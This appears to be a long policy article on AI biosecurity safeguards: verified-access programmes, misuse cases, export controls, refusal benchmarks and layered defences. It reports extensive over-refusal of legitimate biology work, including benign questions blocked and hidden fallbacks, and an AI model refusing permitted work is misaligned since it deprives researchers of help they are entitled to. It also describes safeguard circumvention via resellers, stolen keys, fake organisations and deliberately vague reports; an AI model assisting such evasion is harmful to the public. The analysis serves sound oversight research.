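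The institute also declares that it has a misconduct policy and a channel for reporting concerns, such as protection for whistleblowers. It must have basic insider-risk controls against misuse by its own staff, and it declares these too. OpenAI's examples are regular access reviews, dividing sensitive duties between several people, and background checks where appropriate. One named person must be responsible for insider threats and actively oversee how colleagues use the programme.

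The institute makes these declarations by ticking boxes. OpenAI can demand evidence, but the contract doesn't commit it to inspecting anything. False or outdated information counts as a material breach, which is a serious threat to a university with a reputation and assets to lose, but much less of one to a front company set up to pass this one check.

Once approved, the institute must report any suspected or actual misuse, unauthorised access or breach of the terms within 24 hours. OpenAI can attach new conditions to access, or suspend or end it at its sole discretion without a refund. If someone uses the institute's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party brings a claim, the institute must cover OpenAI's damages and legal costs. The only exception is for government bodies that the law prevents from agreeing to this.

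The customer therefore has to do much of the monitoring. This is partly sensible, because an institute knows when a technician has resigned or a project has lost its funding, and OpenAI doesn't. But the 24-hour rule helps only if someone at the institute notices a problem. The indemnity also has no stated limit, so a cautious university lawyer might advise against signing, even if the research is harmless.

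### What approval unlocks

OpenAI directs organisations that need its strongest biology capabilities to a separate model. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it in April for qualified enterprise customers in the United States. Since 11 September, eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment.

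At launch, GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4, the mainline general model of the time, on six of 11 tasks in a test of laboratory research skills, with the largest gain in designing the materials for DNA cloning. OpenAI also tested it on unpublished RNA sequences from a gene-therapy company. The best of ten submissions outscored more than 95% of human experts at predicting what a sequence does and about 84% at designing new ones. A scientist who asks only once should expect weaker results.

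Anthropic gives verified users fuller access to an existing model instead of building a specialised one. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives vetted organisations the biology capabilities of Mythos. The programme had not opened enrolment to scientists generally at the end of August 2026, but they can now apply.

A comparison on Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 suggests that much of the benefit comes from removing safeguards. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. Opus 5.5, a model in general release, scored 82.6% when Anthropic switched its safeguards off. For this task at least, a biologist who had an unrestricted Opus 5.5 would gain little from Mythos 5.2.

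The cyber programmes are older and more finely graded. Project Glasswing gave Mythos to selected organisations that protect critical software, and one expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it could not release such a model generally because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong and precise enough safeguards. It planned to prioritise providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

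The Cyber Verification Program admits a broader group of security professionals and initially loosened the safeguards on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. SecurityWeek reported that any Opus 5 user could search source code for flaws, but the classifiers blocked penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) and writing working exploits. Enrolled companies and researchers could use a version with looser restrictions.

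In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divided the programme into three tiers and added Mythos 5.1 and future models. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work. Approval can be specific to particular accounts and uses. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an e-mail that the firm Fintable made public, Anthropic said it had adjusted the safeguards on the firm's listed accounts for the cyber uses Fintable had described.

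| Programme | What it unlocks | Whom the developer approves | Checks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology (OpenAI) | Life-science work on mainline models | An organisation, for the activities in its application | The customer's own oversight, 24-hour reporting, and OpenAI's right to suspend access |
| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | A specialised life-science model | An organisation, which limits use to approved staff | Governance requirements and a secure environment |
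| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | The biology capabilities of Mythos | An organisation | Storage of conversations for 30 days by default, for monitoring |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Fewer cyber blocks on Opus, Sonnet and Mythos, in three tiers | A security team or researcher, through listed accounts | The remaining classifiers; 30-day storage for Mythos, with exceptions |
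| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Early access to Mythos | Selected organisations that protect critical software | 30-day storage by default on current Mythos models |

Any of these programmes could adopt Marshall and colleagues' proposal to keep refusing questions about the most strictly regulated pathogens, even from verified users. OpenAI's public terms don't specify which refusals it relaxes for verified users, so an institute may learn only after approval whether the model will answer the virologist's question.

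### Five cases from Anthropic's threat report

Verification assumes that knowing who someone is helps a developer judge what they intend. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) offers some of the first public evidence on that assumption, including five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had previously published such evidence about its own platform.

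Two cases concerned research that could make a virus more dangerous. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants proposed to study changes that would help the virus spread and evade immunity. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

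Anthropic traced the request to a platform that resold access to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where the company doesn't offer its service. The platform hid its users' locations and used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

In the other virus case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers limited the researcher to its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The company describes the models' help as mainly clerical, but it included study design, which goes beyond clerical work.

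The classifiers did not stop the other three projects. In about an hour, one customer of a different reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The project focused on weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins in state-supported programmes, largely with medical aims. The classifiers on the models they used were meant to keep novices from making known weapons, so these two cases fell outside their purpose.

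Anthropic does not allege that any of these scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. Withholding these details protects people who may be innocent, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the company's judgement. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the matter "an incredibly nuanced situation", according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

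Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it considers adversarial, and found roughly 35 separate research efforts that had got around its limits. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable dual-use potential.

### What a credential proves

A credential is useful evidence only if people with harmless aims are more likely to have it than people with harmful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of genuine biologists can prove an institutional affiliation but only 3% of malicious novices can. Passing the check then cuts the odds that an applicant is a malicious novice rather than a genuine biologist by a factor of 30. If 90% of the scientists in a state weapons programme can also prove an affiliation, the check doesn't help distinguish them from genuine biologists.

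The five cases are close to the second situation. The influenza researcher had what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. Apart from their location and the way they hid it, several of these scientists could probably have met OpenAI's written criteria for identity, affiliation and a purpose that fits the institution's mission.

Asking applicants about their purpose can also fail because an honest answer may be wrong. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them the programme's overall aim. Such people would pass an identity check, a background check and perhaps an interview.

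Information about the institution can still help identify requests that need a closer look. The chikungunya request worried Anthropic partly because civilian applicants were planning to work at a military institute, and that mismatch prompted a wider investigation.

Concealment is more ambiguous. Everyone in an unsupported country, including cancer researchers, has to hide their location to use Claude, and the sweep suggests that most people who do so are doing ordinary science. One of the five researchers appears to have hidden a toxin's identity from their funders, which is more suspicious because a regional block doesn't explain it.

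Anthropic concludes that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities. Its cases support part of its argument, that a classifier cannot reliably infer intent from technical text, but they also show that a credential is not reliable evidence of intent. Verification gives the developer an identifiable party to question, suspend or report, and a stated purpose to compare with later use. These advantages depend on continued monitoring, which Anthropic also calls necessary.

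How much this limitation matters depends on which attackers are the main concern. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled people and states. Verification should be quite effective against unskilled individuals, who rarely have a laboratory to vouch for them, but less so against states, which can supply the laboratory, the paperwork and the referees.

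### How an approval goes wrong

Criminals can gain access to an approved account. According to Anthropic, criminals associated with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks. They attacked other organisations with it, including a French retail chain. OpenAI's 24-hour reporting rule would not help until the customer discovered the theft. A verified laboratory's key would also be more valuable to a thief, because fewer classifiers would restrict its use.

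Sharing and resale cause a similar problem even when nothing is stolen, because a developer that verifies its direct customer has not necessarily verified the person using the model. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application looked like a single user but served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. After Anthropic's bans, users of the chikungunya platform continued to reach Anthropic's models through partner companies that stored no data.

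Insiders are harder to find because their identity and affiliation are genuine. The researcher who was redesigning toxins wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions vague. The reports alone would not have revealed which toxins the project involved, but Anthropic could see from the conversations that the vagueness was intentional. An institute that relies on its own paperwork could easily miss such a case.

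This makes one of Anthropic's exceptions awkward, because it leaves some of the least restricted users among the least observed. Some customers of the Cyber Verification Program already had agreements that Anthropic would store none of their conversations. Eligible customers can keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic's system for monitoring data in the customer's own storage is ready. The exception applies to cybersecurity, not to the life sciences programme.

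False applications can be simple. One user who worked on a torpedo-defence system posed as a US defence manufacturer, but Anthropic judged that the user was associated with a Chinese one. An Iranian operator used free accounts across 16 single-member organisations. It is easy to create an organisation on paper, so checking only the name and registration will not exclude a determined applicant. OpenAI requires the research to fit the institution's mission, which is harder to fake if someone checks publications, premises and staff, but those checks take time and favour established institutions.

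An honest application can also become inaccurate. A laboratory may get approval for vaccine work, then take on a project that nobody assessed. Both companies tie approval to the uses an applicant describes, but somebody has to compare that description with later use. A long record of harmless use provides little reassurance. A Russian group that designed software for an armed drone swarm had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

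These failures involved accounts on Anthropic's generally available models. The company found no misuse involving Fable or Mythos, apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities. That is mildly encouraging, but few organisations had access to Mythos during the period and the life sciences programme had barely begun. The cases show how verification could fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it will.

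### Who cannot get in

OpenAI's requirements suit a large company or university with a legal department. An independent researcher cannot meet them because they have no institution to confirm an affiliation or oversee the work. A university's approval might cover a student on a supervised course, since supervised education is a permitted use, but a student with a private project is in the same position as the independent researcher.

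Small firms can apply but may struggle with the controls. In a three-person start-up, the founder who uses the model most may also be the person who monitors for misuse. The indemnity also deters small firms, since one large claim could bankrupt them.

Some scientists can't get access because of where they work. For its first five months, GPT-Rosalind was unavailable to laboratories outside the United States. Anthropic's regional policy bars users in unsupported countries whatever their purpose, so it excludes the civilian scientists behind most of the 35 research efforts as well as the few who might be dangerous. The researchers who used resellers got access anyway, so the policy probably has the most effect on scientists who follow it.

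Selective access also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power that helps decide which defenders get the best tools. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. If a developer approves one firm and rejects its rival, the approved firm may be able to offer its clients more. The same could happen between drug companies, or between a famous university and a lesser-known one.

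The developers have responded mainly by widening their programmes and lowering costs. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide. It also offers everyone a free add-on that connects its mainline models to more than 50 biological databases and tools. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 subscriptions for scientists around the world. Standard subscriptions are free for a year, and those with higher usage limits cost $15 a month.

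These offers help researchers who are short of money, but they do less for those without an institution, because Anthropic still provides access to restricted biology through its verification programme. A student with a free subscription may be able to analyse far more data than before but still be unable to get an answer about virology from the best model.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic has also tried offering a particular task instead of the unrestricted model. Companies on its enterprise plan can use a product called Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan their own code for flaws and suggest repairs, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The company also promised $35 million in credits to people who fix open-source software. A similar product in biology might run a defined analysis for an independent researcher without answering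 open-ended questions about viruses. It would be hard to find analyses that help researchers but are of little use to an attacker.

### The export-control interruption of June 2026

A laboratory that passes every check can still lose access suddenly. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign staff.

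Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. US citizens lost access under an order that was not aimed at them, and so did vetted Mythos users, whose identities Anthropic had already checked.

The government's concern was cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Biologists lost access to their model because of a safeguard weakness unrelated to biology.

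Anthropic restored access in stages. In late June, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had won approval to restore Mythos 5 to some users, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that it had worked with the government on the risks. US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure got access first, according to GovConWire. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In its notice about Mythos 5, Anthropic mentioned only a set of US organisations.

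An interruption of less than three weeks is an inconvenience for someone drafting a paper, but it could do more damage to a laboratory that had built the model into automated experiments, or to a hospital investigating an outbreak. When access returned in stages, defenders of infrastructure also got it before scientists, and Americans before everyone else. A foreign laboratory could do nothing to get access sooner, even with impeccable credentials.

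Nationality is also a problem within a single institution. Most research institutes employ people from several countries, and the virologist might be a foreign postdoc at an American university. Under an order like June's, the university's approval would not cover that person. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of their AI users.

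More thorough identity checks might have spared some users, because Anthropic could have cut off only the people the order named. Foreign scientists would still have been excluded for just as long. But when Anthropic was considering such checks in June, Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* warned that the company might store scans of identity documents, photographs or video, and measurements of users' faces. Platforms that host open-weight models can also ask for identification, but only before the download.

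A laboratory can reduce its dependence on a single developer by keeping its methods and data in a form that another model can use, and by testing the replacement in advance. Switching to another American developer might not be enough. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so two suppliers faced restrictions at about the same time. An open-weight model on the laboratory's own computers would keep running under such an order, but it may be less capable.

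## What the barriers cost legitimate researchers

Most scientists use the public version of a model, which has the same safeguards for them as for any other user. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who uses leading models for bioengineering, described the daily experience as "one of frustration" in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* in May 2026. Such complaints are common, but they don't show how often models refuse legitimate work or how much dangerous work the same safeguards stop. In 2026, three research groups, one including Boyle, published tests that measure both.

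### Scoring benign and hazardous prompts together

A low refusal rate for legitimate requests means little on its own, because a system that approved everything would refuse none of them. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system that screens AI agents' plans for genome engineering, and reports that it refused none of 288 legitimate plans. With a sample of that size, the true refusal rate could still be about 1%. The plans also followed fixed templates, so the result doesn't cover the many ways scientists phrase requests.

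Youden's J combines the two kinds of error in one number:

J = share of hazardous prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A perfect system scores 1. A system that refuses everything, refuses nothing or decides by coin toss scores 0. A system scores below 0 if it refuses benign prompts more often than hazardous ones. In LatchBio's test, Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the threats and blocked 55% of the routine work, so its J is 0.76 − 0.55 = 0.21. Nemotron caught 9% and blocked 12%, so its J is −0.03.

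J weights the two shares equally, but a developer that considers a single miss catastrophic could reasonably accept a low J in return for fewer misses. The score also depends on which prompts are classified as hazardous in the test, which is contentious for dual-use research.

### BioTIER: direct questions about biology

Between April and July 2026, Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models from ten developers BioTIER's 542 questions, ten times each. Three of the tested models decided by majority vote whether each answer contained what the user had asked for. Answers with warnings still counted as answers, but generic information counted as a refusal.

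Models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the 398 restricted questions. Most models answered more than 98% of the 144 benign questions, but the strictest Claude models answered fewer. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76%, Opus 4.7 answered 79%, and several others answered between 86% and 89%. J is therefore about 0.73 for Sonnet 4.6 and roughly 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered nearly everything.

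Most of the benign questions that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused were written to be close to the boundary. Claude models were also more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. In July, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* called over-refusal "a minority failure mode" and attributed it to errors in judging borderline risks.

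That conclusion leaves out the researchers whom the barriers probably hinder most. The virologist's question about measuring virus belongs to the restricted set, so BioTIER counts a refusal as correct. Its benign score reflects the burden on students, doctors and biologists in other fields, but not on scientists who do dual-use work. The benign questions are also generally shorter and more conceptual than the restricted ones, and the test doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

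### Scores that change after release

Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four leading models on 2 July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the restricted questions had risen by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was about the same. No model's score on the benign questions changed by more than about two points. Gemini therefore became much stricter with almost no effect on ordinary biology questions, which suggests that developers don't face a fixed trade-off between answering restricted questions and refusing benign ones.

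SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign questions on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November. The model refused about 99% of the restricted questions on both dates.

These figures are far worse than any in the July results, and the refusals on 29 October can't all have been close calls. Opus 5.5 refused about 90 benign questions that day, but only 60 of the benign questions come from themes near the boundary, so at least 30 of the refusals concerned ordinary subjects such as immunology or biochemistry. A week later it refused about 62, nearly all of which could have been near the boundary. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 with safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's, so Fable may also have been blocking a lot of ordinary biology, even after the August rewrite of its classifier.

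Over the same autumn, Grok 4.7's refusal rate on restricted questions fell from 88.5% to about 80%, while it answered 97–99% of benign ones. Its J in November was about 0.78, compared with 0.56 for Opus 5.5. But Grok answered about 20% of the restricted questions and Opus about 1%, so a developer mainly worried about catastrophe might still prefer the Opus safeguards. SecureBio attributes the changes in both models' results to blocking by the surrounding system rather than the models.

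### RefusalBench: the same task with different proteins

Protein design is a common use of AI in drug research, and it produces designs that a laboratory can make. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set differ only in their target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a pathogen that requires care, or a toxin or protein from one of the most dangerous pathogens. Any difference in refusals within a set should therefore come from the target. In May 2026, the team put the 141 requests to 19 models, five times each, along with 15 explicitly harmful requests as a check.

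| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J (dual-use) | Explicitly harmful refused | J (explicitly harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 100% | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 | 100% | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 100% | 0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 100% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 96.0% | 0.922 |
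| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 100% | 0.085 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.013 | 1.3% | 0.013 |

A high refusal rate is a poor sign of safety. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of all requests, more than any other model, but hardly distinguished a human protein from a toxin. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh in overall refusals but had the best J for dual-use requests.

Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use request in the test, so Opus 4.7, two versions later, could not improve on that result. Opus 4.7 also refused more than twice as many benign requests, which made it less useful to researchers with no visible gain on these prompts. Its safeguards may have become harder to get around, but the test did not measure that.

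Suppose that 100 in every million protein-design requests are hazardous and that Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 behave as they did in the test. Per million requests, Opus would stop about 18 more hazardous ones than Grok and refuse about 736,000 more benign ones, or roughly 40,000 for each additional hazardous request stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 18 requests could do, which J does not measure.

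Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the explicitly harmful requests but helped with most of the dual-use ones, often with caveats or omissions. Under BioTIER's rule for the general public, a model should refuse dual-use requests, which makes Gemini one of the weaker models. But these prompts describe legitimate research, so a model should help if the user is a verified scientist, and by that standard Gemini is one of the best.

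Refusal rates also varied with the kind of task. When the target was a harmless human protein, the Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure but 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Across all 19 models, 20% of responses to benign requests were refusals, and another 18% were evasive or left out part of what the user had asked for.

### BioSecBench-Refusal: work with data files

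Scientists increasingly give a model a whole job, with data files and software, instead of a single question. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on jobs like this, running some models in two different agent programs, for a total of 16 configurations. It used 61 routine tasks from published research, including one that resembles developing an antivenom. It also used 46 fictional red-team tasks, each with a hazard in the attached data that becomes clear only on analysis.

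The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks, so their J would be negative. The gap widened as the work required stricter laboratory containment, at least up to the second-highest level. There were too few tasks at the highest level to tell whether the trend continued.

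Most of the refusals came from filters the provider runs around the model. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters respond to the wording of a request rather than to the biology in the files.

The design of the test exaggerates this problem. The routine tasks often contain alarming words such as "pathogen", and the experts wrote the red-team tasks to avoid such words, so a filter that responds to words was bound to do badly. The results show that such filters can miss a well-hidden hazard, but they don't show that the filters refuse everyday biology more often than everyday misuse. Wintermute and colleagues also warn that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", so a cautious developer might deliberately refuse some of them.

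They also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of performing it. GPT-5.5 and the Grok models refused 14.5–19.6% of the red-team tasks, up from 13%. But GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the routine tasks, up from 4%. These figures are preliminary because few requests got past the filters. They suggest that more reasoning may catch some hidden hazards, but that a model told to look for danger may also flag routine tasks as dangerous.

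### Where the three tests agree

All three tests found very large differences between developers, with Claude models among the strictest. Their results also suggest that filters around the model are a major source of refusals, but they differ on how common over-refusal is. GPT-5.5 answered at least about 98% of BioTIER's benign questions but refused 58% of the benign requests in RefusalBench. Kimi K2.6 refused fewer than 30% of BioTIER's restricted questions but more than 90% of RefusalBench's benign requests.

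Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this, because asking how something works is different from asking a model to design it. Access routes may matter too, since a service that hosts another company's model can add its own filters. No model has a single over-refusal rate for all of biology. Opus 4.7 has a J of 0.74 on BioTIER and 0.23 on RefusalBench. A laboratory choosing a model would learn more from trying 50 of its own typical requests than from any published score.

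### A question about soap

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (Constantinides and Quick, 2026) describes over-refusal in practice. Laboratories use saponin, a soap-like plant compound, to break open the human cells in a patient's sample and remove their DNA, which makes microbes easier to identify. In September, the two microbiologists asked several models to search the literature and explain how this works.

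Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and all four open-weight models answered. Quick, who wrote the question, graded the answers. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 85% at their maximum effort setting, while Opus 5 scored 75% at a lower setting, "high". At "high", the open-weight models scored 60–75%, so none beat Opus 5. DeepSeek's answers cost four or five cents each, and Opus 5's answer cost $2.15.

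The comparison shows that a refusal sometimes provides no protection, because a scientist or an attacker could get a good answer elsewhere for a few cents. It used only one question and one grader, so it can't establish which model is better or how often Opus 5.5 refuses such work.

### Lost time and unreliable results

A refusal is a minor problem if the user only has to rephrase a question. But Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of an automated project stops the whole project, even when the other steps would have worked. If each step had an independent 5% chance of refusal, a ten-step project would fail about 40% of the time. They also cite an earlier test of protein-design agents in which three of six leading models refused every task.

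Unpredictable refusals make planning harder. Constantinides and Quick describe a week in which Opus refused to explain the basic term "k-mer" (a short stretch of genetic sequence) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. In June, Silicon Canals reported that a disease-modelling researcher had triggered Fable 5's biology classifier at the start of new sessions, even when the only message was "Hello". The benchmarks count refusals but don't measure the time researchers lose to them, and Marshall and colleagues leave it to later work to measure how much refusals actually hinder scientists.

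Changing safeguards can also make results impossible to reproduce. Researchers who use a model to, say, sort thousands of abstracts need it to behave the same way next month. Models drift for other reasons too. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked OpenAI models on identical materials-science problems for 18 months and found that their accuracy varied by 9% to 19%. The usual advice is to report the exact model version and the date. When safeguards change, the date may be more informative than the version, since Opus 5.5's benign score rose by 19 points in a week under the same name.

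Fallback to a weaker model can also skew research results. If a laboratory sorts its abstracts with Fable, a weaker model may handle some of them, mostly those on virology or toxicology. The errors would then cluster in those subjects instead of averaging out, and researchers can correct for this only if they know which answers came from the fallback. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), which concerns simulations of human behaviour, warns that hidden guardrails can change an experiment without the researcher noticing.

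Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden restrictions on some requests about AI development. Within days, according to a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, the company apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and made the fallback visible, as it already was for biology. The company said it had hidden the restrictions because users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. Visible safeguards are probably better for scientists, even if they cause an occasional extra refusal.

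Constantinides and Quick advise biologists in restricted fields to keep a backup model for tasks that Claude refuses. This is sensible for the individual, but they must then maintain and check two sets of methods. If the backup is an open-weight model on the laboratory's own computers, no developer can monitor the work. A classifier that drives away honest virologists therefore leaves its developer knowing less about what normal virology looks like.

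### Who pays for each barrier

Training-data filtering affects every user of the filtered model, including people with impeccable credentials. Most lose very little, because they never ask about the missing subject. Those who do ask may not notice the gap, because the model can give a confident wrong answer, whereas a classifier would have shown a notice that the request was blocked. They cannot appeal or apply for an exception unless the developer also keeps an unfiltered version.

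Classifiers mostly hinder people whose work resembles something dangerous. A virologist may see several blocks a day and a botanist none. Classifiers also affect teachers and students who ask about the history of bioweapons or the principles of biosafety, both of which BioTIER includes among its benign themes. The blocks are at least visible and reversible, and the Opus 5.5 scores show how quickly a developer can reduce them. Until the developer does so, scientists in restricted fields pay for a leading model but get the answers of an older one.

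The burden of verified access begins before researchers ask a question, with paperwork, oversight and legal risk that a large university can absorb more easily than a small firm. Approval can then remove much of the burden that classifiers impose. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives access to Mythos and also relaxes the biology safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, so it could help even a laboratory that doesn't need the most powerful model.

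Verification therefore shifts the burden of classifiers onto researchers who aren't approved. Once established laboratories have verified access, a developer has less reason to make its public classifiers precise, and the complaints that might have led it to fix them will come from people with less influence. A virologist who works independently or in an unsupported country faces the strictest version of the classifier and can't apply for verified access, so an open-weight model may be the only one that answers their questions.

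## Whether the barriers fail together

An approved virologist may still have requests screened by classifiers, and may use a model that never learned the most dangerous material. Developers accept this duplication because every barrier misses something, and another may stop what the first lets through. Engineers call this defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it when discussing misuse. How much protection an extra barrier adds depends on failure correlation, the degree to which two barriers miss the same cases.

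### The arithmetic of two barriers

Suppose one barrier misses 5% of harmful requests and another misses 10%. If the misses are independent, a harmful request that gets past the first barrier is no more likely than any other to get past the second. Then 0.5% of harmful requests (0.05 × 0.10) get past both, a tenth of what the better barrier misses alone.

When the misses are not independent, the formula needs a further term:

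P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two barriers' misses. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the barriers tend to miss the same requests, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. The formula is exact for any two barriers that judge the same request. In the example, the square root is about 0.065.

| Correlation (ρ) | Missed by both barriers | Share of the first barrier's misses that the second one stops |
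|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.6 | 4.4% | 12% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 makes joint misses about five times as common as they would be if the barriers failed independently. With these two miss rates, the correlation can be at most 0.69. At that level, the second barrier misses everything the first one misses, so it adds no protection.

A less accurate barrier can therefore be the better addition. If the second barrier missed 30% of harmful requests but its misses were independent of the first's, only 1.5% would get past both. Dung and Mai argue that research priorities should reflect this, because a technique that fails in unusual circumstances is often worth more than one that fails less often but at the same time as the others. In their example, ten layers each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if they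 are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

Dung and Mai studied alignment techniques, which are meant to keep AI systems from causing harm, rather than barriers against misuse. They checked seven techniques against seven general conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses. Their analysis was theoretical, so it gives no value for ρ.

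### An event that disables every barrier

Some failures affect all the barriers at once. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for layered AI safeguards, gives a bound for this case. Let γ be the chance of an event that disables every barrier, and suppose the barriers are independent the rest of the time. Then:

P(all miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If γ is 1%, the two barriers in the example jointly miss up to 1.5% of harmful requests instead of 0.5%. A third barrier that misses 10% lowers that upper limit to 1.05%. Adding more barriers cannot bring it below 1%, because the event would disable those too. To get below 1%, a developer has to make the event rarer.

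Eslamimehr warns that layers fail together when they share training data, an underlying model, a written policy or infrastructure. For example, if the same software runs the classifiers and checks who has approval, one fault could switch off both.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Some proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and using the output that most of them produced. Supporters assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

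Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, all from the same specification, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million more. Six never failed on the million tests, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of them.

If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

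The students had not copied from each other, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is not always true once a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can form a straight line. People working separately made the same mistakes on the hard parts of the problem.

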